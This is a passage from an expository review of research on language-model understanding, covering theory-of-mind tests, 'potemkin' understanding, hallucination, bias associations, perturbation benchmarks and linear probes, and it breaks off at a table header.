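- **A reminder.** The model first answers the mental-state question. The researchers then put that question and the model's own answer in front of the behaviour or judgement question.
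- **A solved example.** The prompt contains a behaviour question from the same family of scenarios, together with the correct answer.
- **Test-time training.** A program adjusts a small set of added weights in three steps, using the same solved example. It resets them before the next question.

The table gives Llama's scores in per cent.

| Help | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
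| None | 99.4 | 28.9 | 26.2 |
| Reminder | 99.2 | 63.2 | 34.0 |
| Solved example | 99.4 | 66.0 | 14.0 |
| Test-time training | 99.2 | 37.1 | 26.4 |
| Reminder and test-time training | 99.8 | 69.7 | 33.7 |

The reminder more than doubled the behaviour score, and test-time training added only a further 6.5 points. Because the reminder repeats the model's own answer, it adds no new information about the story, but it does indicate that Mary's ignorance matters for the next question. Llama could therefore often use the belief when reminded of it, which is evidence for latent competence in predicting behaviour.

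Larger models responded the same way. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, a reminder raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour questions and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement questions. Llama 3.1 405B improved from 58.2% to 89.5% on behaviour, but only from 10.0% to 25.8% on judgement. A general instruction to think step by step helped much less than an instruction to think about what each person is aware of. With both the reminder and the awareness instruction, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B averaged between 94% and 97% over the three types of question.

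### What recovery proves

Success after seeing solved examples is weaker evidence of latent competence than success after a reminder, because the examples contain a correct answer. In SimpleToM, the correct behaviour is always what someone who lacks the relevant information would do. A model may pick up this pattern from a single example without reasoning about anyone's beliefs.

The judgement scores give some reason to suspect this. If the example had led Llama to take into account what Mary knows, its judgements should have improved along with its predictions, since both depend on her ignorance. Instead, its judgement score fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. Qwen's fell from 74.0% to 45.4%, while its behaviour score rose by about 10 points. But GPT-oss's judgement score rose from 3.1% to 26.8%. It reached 42.2% when the example came from a different family of scenarios, though even that is below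 chance.

Training makes it even harder to tell whether a higher score reflects an ability the model already had. Saxena and colleagues compared two kinds of test-time training on Hi-ToM, a test with nested questions such as where Alice thinks Bob thinks an object is. One trained the model to choose the correct answers to solved questions, and the other trained it to predict the text of the stories. Both used the same number of steps and the same added weights. Llama's score rose from 41.4% to 54.4% after training on the answers and did not change after training on the stories. The gain therefore depended on the correct answers, but the experiment does not show whether they brought out an existing ability or taught part of it.

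Saxena and colleagues conclude from this that if help improves a model's score, ordinary testing underestimates what the model can achieve, but the improvement does not prove that the model already had all the necessary knowledge. A failure to improve is also inconclusive, because the researchers may only have tried the wrong kind of help. In DynToM, a test about how people's mental states change over five scenes, researchers gave Llama a table with every correct belief, emotion, intention and action, and its overall score rose only from 19.7% to 22.0%. Solved examples raised the score to 32.6%. Without that second result, the small gain from the table would suggest a lack of capacity, since the model had been given all the mental states.

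DynToM and a third test, OpenToM, also show that the gap is not always large. The table gives it in percentage points.

| Test | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-oss 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleToM | 21.0 | 71.9 | 63.6 |
| OpenToM | 8.5 | 5.2 | −0.8 |
| DynToM | −7.3 | 13.7 | 4.9 |

A model can show a small gap because it does poorly on both kinds of question. On OpenToM, Llama answered 46.1% of the explicit questions and 40.9% of the applied ones correctly. OpenToM's two kinds of question are also less closely related than SimpleToM's. In one OpenToM story, Diego moves a scarf from a basket into a donation bin while Amir watches. The explicit question is how Amir feels about the move, and the applied question is how the fullness of the basket changes from his point of view. Knowing how Amir feels does not help answer the applied question. SimpleToM meets the information criterion much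 better because its three questions concern the same missing piece of information. It is therefore the better test of whether models use what they can state, although the constant "no" probably makes its gap look larger than it is.

Saxena and colleagues' models all have between 7 and 20 billion weights. GPT-5's results show that a much stronger model can also have the gap, but they don't show how large the gap is in later models.

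### Potemkin understanding

Predicting what Mary will do takes some common sense about shopping as well as a belief about Mary. Definitions might seem to offer a cleaner test, since a person who can define a concept should be able to recognise an example of it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) built a general argument on this expectation in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*.

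Mancoridis and colleagues begin by asking why exams work for people. No exam can cover every use of a concept, but people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will give the wrong definition and write haikus with the same mistake. A few well-chosen questions can therefore expose all the usual misunderstandings. The researchers call such a set of questions a keystone.

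More formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that labels every relevant text *x*, such as a definition or an example, as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is *f\**, and *F_h* is the set of all interpretations that people might have. A keystone *S* is a smallest set of texts for which, given any *f* in *F_h*:

if f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

The guarantee covers only interpretations in *F_h*, the ones a person might have. A language model might have a different interpretation, which matches the correct one, *f\**, on every keystone question but differs from it on other questions. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham Potemkin villages. If models are capable of it, a high score on an exam designed for people does not show that a model understands the subject.

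"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" measured how often models can define a concept but fail to apply it. Seven models each defined 32 concepts: 12 from literature, such as haiku and slant rhyme, 9 from game theory, and 11 psychological biases. The researchers judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. The models then had to classify examples, generate new ones under certain constraints, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit the concept.

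The potemkin rate is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. In the classification task, where random guessing is right half the time, the researchers double this share so that a rate of 1 corresponds to guessing. They don't rescale the rates for the other two tasks.

| Model | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
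| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| All seven models | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A classification rate of 0.55 is twice the error rate, so the models misclassified about 27% of the examples and got about 73% right. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses on the rest, it will get (1 − k) / 2 of all the questions wrong, so the doubled figure is 1 − k, the share on which it had to guess. But a reader who takes 0.55 for the error rate itself will think the models did much worse than they did. For this reason, a post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, reverses the doubling in other results from the same study.

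### Objections to the potemkin argument

The argument holds only if people who can define a concept can also use it, and the study includes no human scores to confirm this. Instead, Mancoridis and colleagues rely on examples of mistakes that they judge no one who understood the concept would make. Many of the mistakes fit that description, such as GPT-4o's failure to produce a rhyme after explaining the rhyme scheme. But students often recite definitions they can't apply, and the researchers accept that one might not trust a student's definition of the quadratic formula until the student had used it a few times.

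They therefore repeated the analysis with a stricter keystone, which required a correct definition and several correct classifications. The models did only modestly better on further questions. However, a model now counted as having understood a concept only if it answered ten more questions correctly. A model that gets each question right 90% of the time would get all ten right only about 35% of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). The formal definition is just as strict. A single wrong answer means that *f* differs from *f\**, so a poet who miscounts the syllables in one line would also fail.

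Some of the tasks also test more than understanding of the concept. For the literary techniques, a prompt might require an example about friendship that uses dialogue and contains the word "gravity". For the biases, a model had to illustrate two of them and avoid a third. The classification task used Reddit posts by people asking whether they were overreacting, and the majority view of three psychologists counted as correct. A person could understand the spotlight effect, the tendency to overestimate how much others notice you, and still disagree with that majority about a particular post. The generation scores are based on only one response per model and concept, so each model's score has a standard error of about 0.09.

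A second experiment avoids most of these problems. The researchers asked a model to produce either an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether the text was an example. Nobody else has to judge the text, and a person who understood the concept would rarely disagree with themselves. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, so they contradicted themselves about 30% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, reasoning models that write out intermediate steps before they answer, scored 0.04 and 0.03. These low scores show that a model can at least produce and recognise examples consistently, although some researchers argue that explaining a rule and executing it are separate by design in language models.

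Mancoridis and colleagues also describe an automatic procedure that needs no fixed list of concepts. A model that has answered an exam question correctly writes five related questions, answers them and grades its own answers. In other cases it writes a slightly wrong answer and grades that. The researchers count a potemkin whenever the grade differs from the expected one. The average rate was 0.62, or 0.31 without the doubling. In one example, Claude correctly wrote that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, but then marked this answer as wrong.

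The researchers call this rate a lower bound because the procedure would miss any wrong answers that the model itself accepts. But the rate may overstate how often the model misunderstood a concept, because mismatches can also come from arithmetic slips or from the model accidentally writing a right answer when it should have written a wrong one. This may be why o3-mini, which was almost perfectly consistent in the other experiment, has a rate of 0.66 here.

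The study gives good evidence that a model can define a concept correctly and still fail to use it correctly. It is less convincing on whether these failures are unlike anything people do, because testing that would require giving people the same tasks. The models in both experiments date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

### Choosing the wrong scientist with the right facts

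A definition may leave out something that a task requires. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by asking models separately for the facts on which a choice depends. They wrote descriptions that fit two similar scientists, then added one fact that rules out one of them. Their illustrative example describes a physicist and university teacher, with Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as the candidates, and excludes Einstein by adding that the person did not formulate special relativity.

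In the main version of the test, which has 2,925 questions, the models saw only the description and the two names and could not search the web. Two more questions checked whether they knew the deciding fact about each candidate. The table shows the percentage of wrong choices with less and more thinking before the answer, first for all questions and then for those where the model got both facts right.

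| Model | All, less thinking | All, more thinking | Facts right, less thinking | Facts right, more thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 | 6.2 | 19.0 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2 | 10.6 | 34.5 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8 | 10.3 | 7.9 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2.5 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

With less thinking, Claude had answered both factual questions correctly in 60.7% of the cases where it chose the wrong scientist, so missing knowledge is a poor explanation for most of its errors. The models also rarely made errors in the comparison itself. When Hu, Tong and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight combinations of model and thinking level made no errors, and the highest error rate was 3.4%.

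The models could recall and compare the facts, but they did not always recall them when choosing. Similarly, in SimpleToM, models took Mary's ignorance into account much more often when it appeared in the prompt. More thinking may have helped Claude and DeepSeek in the same way, by letting them write down the facts before deciding. Gemini's low error rate should be interpreted with some caution because Gemini helped write the questions.

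To explain the errors, the researchers propose that a strong association from training can outweigh the deciding fact. Let π be how often an association occurred in the training text, and *c* the probability of the corresponding answer if the model follows that association. Then, approximately:

P(wrong) / P(right) ≥ (π_wrong / π_right) × (c_wrong / c_right)

If text linking special relativity to Einstein is far more common than text supporting the right answer, the ratio may be well above 1. But the derivation assumes that the description does not change the relative plausibility of the two candidates. This nearly assumes what the theory is supposed to explain, which is why the model ignores the deciding fact. The researchers show that assuming only that the description has a limited effect leads to a similar result if the wrong association is common enough.

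They could not measure how often the associations occurred because the training data are not public, and they describe their evidence as behavioural. They also tested a simpler explanation, that models choose the more famous scientist. With less thinking, Claude chose wrongly in 17.4% of the questions where the wrong candidate was more famous, and in 34.2% of the others. Fame alone therefore cannot explain the errors, though an association between a scientist and a particular prize or university still might.

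The same researchers wrote 500 questions about everyday situations, inspired by a puzzle about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. Error rates on the 500 questions ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. These errors look like failures to use obvious knowledge, but the researchers did not ask separately whether the models knew the relevant facts. The errors are therefore weaker evidence of a dissociation than the results on the questions about scientists.

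### Rejecting stereotypes and reproducing them

Models can also reject a stereotype when asked about it and still reproduce it in another task. Psychologists know this pattern from people who hold egalitarian views but sort words faster when the pairings match a stereotype. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapted this kind of test for models. The model received two names or group labels and a list of words, and had to put one of the names or labels next to each word. In a separate test, the model made decisions comparing two people from different groups.

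In one study, eight models trained to behave in line with human values appeared unbiased on standard tests. They still produced stereotyped associations about race, gender, religion and health, such as linking race with criminality and gender with science.

The word test alone does not show that a model contradicts itself, because a model could correctly reject the claim that men are better at science and also have learned that many texts connect men with science. By the information criterion, the direct question and the word test measure different things, since the first requires a judgement about the claim and the second requires knowing which words go together. Choices between people are stronger evidence of a contradiction, because a model that rejects a stereotype should not rely on it when it assigns someone a job.

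The likely cause also differs from the one in Mary's case. Llama could have used its answer about what Mary knew, and a reminder often led it to do so. A model may reject a stereotype mainly because of later training on how to answer such questions, and that training could leave the associations from its original training text largely in place.

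## Changing a solved problem slightly

In a perturbation test, researchers choose changes with a predictable effect on the right answer, so each kind of error suggests something different.

| Change | Right answer | Typical error | What the error suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names in a word problem | Stays the same | Some other answer | The model depends on the wording, or makes occasional slips |
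| An irrelevant detail | Stays the same | An answer that uses the detail | The model does not check what matters to the question |
| New numbers | Changes, but the steps do not | The old answer, or a miscalculation | Memorisation if the old answer returns, otherwise perhaps weak arithmetic |
| A fact that reverses the situation | Changes | The old answer | The familiar version outweighs the new fact |

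GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tests, but *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that its training data probably included the stories psychologists used in them. Because models might be remembering these stories, researchers began to alter them so that the memorised answer would be wrong.

### A bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate"

In one test, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it, reads the label. She should believe the bag contains chocolate, and GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a 99% probability as the ending of "She believes that the bag is full of". When the story continued with Sam opening the bag and looking inside, the model gave "popcorn" a 100% probability. From results like these, Michal Kosinski concluded that language models could pass such tests about as well as nine-year-old children.

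*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) puts the popcorn in a transparent bag that is still labeled "chocolate". Sam can now see the popcorn, so the label should not mislead her. GPT-3.5 still assigned a 95% probability to her believing the bag contains chocolate and 0% to popcorn.

Ullman made three more changes to this story and four to another, in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves it to a box. In the standard version, John thinks the cat is in the basket, and GPT-3.5 gave that answer a probability of 98%. The table shows the probability it gave the same answer after each change made that answer wrong.

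| Change | Old answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Chocolate | 98% |
| A friend she believes has told Sam about the popcorn | Chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Chocolate | 87% |
| Both of the cat's containers are transparent | First container | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around the room | First container | 97% |
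| Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat | First container | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | First container | 99% |

Ullman argues that failures like these should count for more than an average score. If a machine gets a hundred small products right but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised a table rather than learned to multiply. The argument is sound as long as the machine fails consistently and the altered problem has one clear answer.

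Neither condition holds for every result. Ullman also tried a second ending for the transparent bag, in which Sam is delighted to have found it and "loves eating" something. GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn, the right answer, by 58% to 36%. An earlier version of the paper reported a failure here, which Ullman traced to an accidental double space in the prompt. With the extra space, GPT-3.5 favoured chocolate, at 53%. A probability near 50% is therefore weak evidence of either success or failure, though stray spaces are unlikely to explain eight results between 87% and 99%.

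Some of the altered stories are also less clear than the originals. The phone call story still says that John doesn't know what happened in the room while he was away, even though Mark has told him what he was going to do. Ullman bases the expected answers on research into what young children understand about seeing, reading and being told things. That research supports the principles behind the answers, but people might still find these particular stories confusing.

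### Finding the step that fails

Shapira and colleagues tested the transparent container more systematically and found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right only 18.8% of the time. Guessing between the two foods would give 50%, so the models were consistently choosing the label. To find out why, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, took 14 of these stories, added one inference at a time to the text, and collected 20 answers per story from 2023 versions of both models. In their example, Anna finds a container of ice cream labelled "jam", reads the label and is delighted. The model has to say which of the two foods she loves eating.

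| Wording added to the transparent version | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1% | 20.4% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 18.9% | 20.4% |
| Anna looks at the container after reading the label | 37.1% | 40.4% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 54.3% | 89.6% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | not tested | 55.7% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | not tested | 27.1% |

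Explaining that people can see through the container made no difference. GPT-4 improved greatly only when the story said that Anna recognised the contents. The last two rows show that neither a longer text nor another mental verb explains most of this gain. Pi and colleagues infer that GPT-4 had failed to conclude that someone who looks at something recognises it.

This makes it harder to argue that GPT-4 could only repeat the standard answer, because it usually gave the other one once the text supplied the missing step. But the added sentence nearly states what Anna believes, and the point of the test is to work that out. Hu and Frank's account of task demands offers a related explanation, which is that the altered story requires an inference about seeing as well as one about belief. The wording may also mislead, because Anna reads the label and is then delighted, so a reader could reasonably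 suppose that the label delighted her. Scores from people on the same 14 stories would show how much the wording matters.

### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM 2 on eleven familiar tasks, each in its usual form and in a "counterfactual" form that calls for the same kind of reasoning under different conditions. For instance, the models had to judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, or run programs in a version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0.

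The simplest task was adding two-digit numbers in another base. Base 9 has no digit 9, so a column carries when it reaches nine. In 25 + 37, the right column adds up to twelve, which is one nine with three left over, so you write 3 and carry 1. The answer is 63, where base 10 gives 62. A model that has learned how carrying works should only need to change the number at which it carries.

A model might ignore the instruction and keep working in base 10. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, a much easier question that also depends on the new rule. For addition, they asked which number comes after a given one. In base 9, for example, 20 comes after 18. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in per cent.

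| Test | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension check | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
| Addition, answer only | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| Addition, step by step | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Step by step, after 16 solved examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

GPT-4 could usually count in base 9 but mostly failed to add in it. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. This suggests its success depended partly on how often the base appeared in its training text.

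Most of the other tasks showed a similar drop. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4's accuracy on chess openings fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, where guessing gives 50%, even though it could always identify the swapped pieces' positions. Its accuracy on the programming task fell from 73.5% to 24.8%. There were exceptions, such as PaLM 2 locating objects more accurately when north and south were swapped (95%, up from 84%), perhaps because some plotting software flips the vertical axis.

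A counterfactual task can be harder for people as well as models. Sums in base 9 have more digits on average than in base 10, and base 11 needs an additional digit symbol. In another task, a musician asked for a note of a tune in an unusual key may first recall it in the usual key and then convert it, which adds a step. Wu and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They expect that people would also do worse under time pressure but could adapt given enough time, which is plausible but still a hypothesis in their paper. Comparing bases avoids part of the problem, because it is hard to see why adding in base 16, with six extra digit symbols, should be easier than adding in base 9 unless familiarity helps.

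GPT-4 reached 88.4% in base 9 after seeing sixteen solved sums. Those sums cannot contain the answers to a thousand others, so it must have applied a general method. The examples may have prompted GPT-4 to use a method it already had, or their written steps may have taught it one. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting coexist. Models usually did better than chance under the new rules, and those that were good at the standard task tended to be good at the altered one.

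### School mathematics with new numbers

GSM8K is a widely used set of school math word problems, so some of them are probably in models' training data. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 new versions of the same 100-question test. They also wrote harder versions with extra clauses, and versions with a detail that sounds relevant but isn't. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the 25 models they tested.

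| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the names in a problem affected accuracy less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the drop between the first two columns as a hint that models had seen the original problems, and the variation among the 50 versions as a sign that the models' reasoning was fragile. Others have objected to both claims on statistical grounds.

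The researchers had tested whether the 50 new scores differed from the original score as if that score were an exact figure. But it comes from only 100 questions. When a model gets 85 of them right, as Phi-3-mini did, the standard error is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 100) ≈ 0.036

or 3.6 percentage points. Phi-3-mini's drop of 4.3 points is barely larger than that. Ivanova and colleagues (2025) argued for a test that allows for error in both scores, and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that on those assumptions their results are not statistically significant.

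The variation in Gemma's scores is no more surprising. Across the 50 versions, the scores had a standard deviation of 3.0 points. If a model had a 79.1% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, its scores would have a standard deviation of about 4.1 points through luck alone.

Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that someone who understands a problem should solve it whatever the people in it are called, and someone who doesn't should fail every time. Gemma solved some renamed versions of a problem and failed others. This is a fair objection to treating a model as a weighted coin, but the mixed results show that Gemma is unreliable, which need not be because it memorised answers. People make slips too. The researchers believe these are very rare on such easy problems, though they report no scores from people.

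Stronger evidence in their favour is that 21 of the 25 models scored higher on the original problems than they typically did on the new versions. By chance alone, more of them should have scored lower on the originals. But every model answered the same 100 originals, so if those were slightly easier, all the models would tend to score lower on the new versions. The new versions do have more three-digit answers. In Gemma's written solutions, 98.9% of the calculations were right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. On a problem with four calculations, that difference alone would lower the score by about 2.3 points (0.989⁴ − 0.983⁴), out of the 7.9 that Gemma lost.

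Mistakes on the versions with extra clauses are weaker evidence of memorisation, because anyone would make more mistakes on a longer problem. In one template, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. The hardest version adds a third rate after 25 minutes and a discount on large bills, which changes the answer to $18.

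### Five smaller kiwis

Adding irrelevant details to the problems lowered scores far more than sampling error could. Phi-3-mini scored 67 points lower than on the original problems, and o1-preview scored nearly 19 points lower. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and the much weaker Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. In another problem, which gave the current prices of some school supplies, o1-preview took 10% off the bill because prices had been 10% lower the year before.

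Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models learn to turn every statement into an operation because the problems in their training data contain only what the solution requires. They also showed each model eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant detail. This made almost no difference for several models, although some weaker ones improved a lot. Llama 3 8B did no better after seeing eight examples in which the solution ignored an irrelevant detail.

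Schoolchildren also learn that every number in a problem is there for a reason, and some of the details are not obviously irrelevant. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer ignores the donation, but both o1 models compared only the items left over, which is a defensible reading. The kiwi problem is not ambiguous in this way, but without scores from people, nobody can say how many of the problems are.

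The newest model in the study, o1-preview, dates from September 2024. It did best on the problems with irrelevant details, and its accuracy barely fell on the longer ones, so the small models' sharp drop in accuracy is a poor predictor of how later reasoning models perform.

### Stories in which the character knows

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, returned to false-belief tests with newer models and better-balanced stories. They used 12 scenarios by Trott and colleagues, each in 16 versions. In half of the versions, the main character is away when somebody moves an object, and in the other half she watches, so her belief is true. The last sentence is about either where she "thinks" the object is or where she "goes" to get it. The versions also vary the order in which the text mentions the two places, so that a model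 cannot succeed by always picking the first or the last.

The researchers compared the probabilities that 17 openly available models assigned to the two places, without asking the models a question. For one family, OLMo 2, they could search the training data and confirm that it did not contain the stories. The table shows the accuracy of the OLMo 2 base models in per cent, by number of weights.

| Belief and wording | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
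|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, "goes" | 25.0 | 4.2 | 54.2 | 83.3 |
| False, "thinks" | 29.2 | 56.2 | 93.8 | 97.9 |
| True, "goes" | 77.1 | 100.0 | 89.6 | 75.0 |
| True, "thinks" | 75.0 | 68.8 | 18.8 | 35.4 |

On false-belief questions worded with "thinks", the 13B model does better than people, who answered 83% of the false-belief questions correctly. But when the character has watched the move, the model usually gives the wrong location for the object. A test with only false beliefs would have rewarded this tendency, much as SimpleToM may reward a tendency to answer "no". Across all 17 models, scores on false beliefs rose with model size, while scores on true beliefs fell.

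Kouwenhoven and colleagues trace much of this to the verb. People tend to say "Alex thinks the shop is open" when they doubt it, and "Alex knows" when they are sure. A model trained on such sentences may learn that "thinks" often introduces something false. To test this, the researchers took the difference between a 7B model's hidden states for the "thinks" and "goes" versions, then added it while the model read a "goes" story. Accuracy rose on false beliefs and fell on true ones. Subtracting the difference had the opposite effect, so the model's answers depend on whatever the difference encodes.

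The effect was already present at the end of pretraining. Further training to follow instructions weakened it somewhat, while training for reasoning strengthened it, even though both raised the average score.

The verb in the test sentence may account for part of Ullman's result. The transparent bag is in effect a true-belief story, and GPT-3.5 failed when the sentence contained "believes" but favoured the right answer when it contained "loves eating". The verb can't be the whole explanation, because the models usually failed with "loves eating" too in Pi and colleagues' stories. Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared only two verbs and say that others, including "believe", still need testing.

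Their conclusion is more cautious than Kosinski's or Ullman's. High scores on false-belief stories do not establish a theory of mind, since the same models fail when the belief is true. The failures also do not prove that the models only match surface patterns, because learned associations with a verb could interfere with real reasoning about what a character knows. The researchers would credit a model with theory of mind only if its accuracy did not depend on whether the belief was true. People may not meet that standard either, since adults found the true-belief stories somewhat harder than the false-belief ones, though the gap was far smaller than in the models. Verbs like "think" also shift people's answers in a similar direction to the models'.

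### What a failed variant can show

When a model fails a question about a rule, the cause may be the form of the question, as it often was in the grammar studies. Failure on a variant of a solved problem largely rules this out, because the model has already handled that form. GPT-3.5 could complete the sentence about Sam, and o1-mini can add up fruit. If the variant is clear and no harder than the original, the failure shows that whatever produced the first answer does not work on the variant.

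When a model fails a slightly changed problem, asking it directly about the change can help identify which step went wrong, which the failure alone does not show. Claude 1.3 added correctly in 99.8% of cases in base 10 and 0.2% in base 9, a larger drop than GPT-4's. But it also answered only 47.5% of the counting questions in base 9 correctly, so it may never have understood the new rule. GPT-4 answered 90% of those questions correctly, so most of its trouble was with the addition itself.

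## Reading answers from a model's hidden states

A model may compute the right answer and still give the wrong one. To check, researchers train a linear probe to recover the answer from the model's hidden states. When the probe succeeds and the model fails, they often conclude that the hidden states contain knowledge missing from the model's answers. Whether that conclusion holds depends on what the probe has learned and what the researchers compare the probe with.

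### A probing experiment, step by step

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked small language models to check logical arguments. They used an existing collection of 600 arguments, made by filling each of 30 logical patterns with content from 20 subject areas. The model reads the premises and a candidate conclusion, then answers YES or NO to whether the conclusion follows. Half of the 1,200 items contain the true conclusion. The other half contain a foil, a false conclusion that differs from the true one by a single change in meaning. Most foils reverse a statement, for instance by adding "not", but some only rearrange the words. For example, if the true conclusion is that the application builds and the module counts as tested, the foil may be that the module builds and the application counts as tested.

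Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights, answered YES to all 1,200 items. It was right on exactly half of them, and its answers are no evidence that it can tell a valid conclusion from a foil.

To build the probe, the researchers ran the model on every item and saved its hidden state *h* at one layer, at the position where the answer appears. They then used logistic regression to find weights *w* and a constant *b* that make

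P(valid) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

high for valid conclusions and low for foils. The model itself stays the same throughout. The researchers trained the probe on items from 29 of the patterns and tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until every pattern had been the test once. A probe that only recognised particular arguments would do badly on a pattern it had never met. They also chose the layer using the training patterns alone, because trying every layer on the test items and reporting the best would inflate the score. The choice fell on layer 18 all 30 times.

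The probe reached an AUC of 0.964, so it would score a randomly chosen valid conclusion above a randomly chosen foil about 96% of the time. When the researchers turned its scores into yes-or-no answers, 89.8% were correct.

### What else a probe might pick up

A probe can get a high score by memorising which words go with which label, without reading any judgement of the model's. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a standard check for this, the control task, in which researchers give each word a random label and train the probe again. The model's hidden states cannot contain these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. If a probe scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, its success is weak evidence that it is reading the model's judgement. A score of 55% on the random labels would make that evidence much stronger.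 Villuri and colleagues instead shuffled the labels within each logical pattern, and found that chance would produce a score like theirs at most once in a thousand tries.

The answer may also be predictable from the text alone. The probe clearly beat two baselines that tested this. One measured only how many words the conclusion shared with the premises and reached an AUC of 0.759. The other used a general-purpose text encoder, a separate model that turns text into lists of numbers, and reached 0.642.

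A more revealing check was to remove the premises, since nobody can tell whether a conclusion follows without them. A probe trained on the model's states for the conclusion alone still scored 0.817, compared with 0.962 when the input included the premises, so part of the signal must reflect how plausible the conclusion sounds. For foils that negate a statement, the probe scored 0.933 from the conclusion alone. For foils that gave the same words different roles, it scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. These foils are the best evidence that the model had computed something about whether the conclusion follows from the premises. The overall score of 0.964 reflects both this and plausibility.

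The probe scored at most 0.60 in the first few layers and about 0.95 from layer 16 onward. This suggests that the model computes the verdict over successive layers, and that the probe does not just detect it from the words.

A probe can also fail because of its own design. *Before the Choice* (2026) describes a model that chose competently between two actions, but a probe for information about the continuation the model had not chosen scored only 0.020. A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's observed choice scored 0.195. A follow-up found that the probe's design had made it insensitive to which label was which, so its low score did not prove that the model lacked the information.

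### An analogy test with a missing clue

How to interpret a result from April 2026 depends on the choice of baseline. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) compared probes with prompts on two tasks that involved finding parallels between texts. One used Latin sermons by Augustine, in which neighbouring phrases often mirror each other's form. Given one phrase, the probe or prompted model had to rank other phrases by how closely they paralleled it. The other task was to find short stories that illustrated the same proverb, even if their characters and settings were different.

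The scores are mean average precision, which is higher when the right candidates are nearer the top of a ranking. If the right candidates are in places 1 and 4, precision is 1/1 at place 1 and 2/4 at place 4, so the average is 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1.

| Task | Llama 3, probe | Llama 3, prompt | GPT-5.2, prompt |
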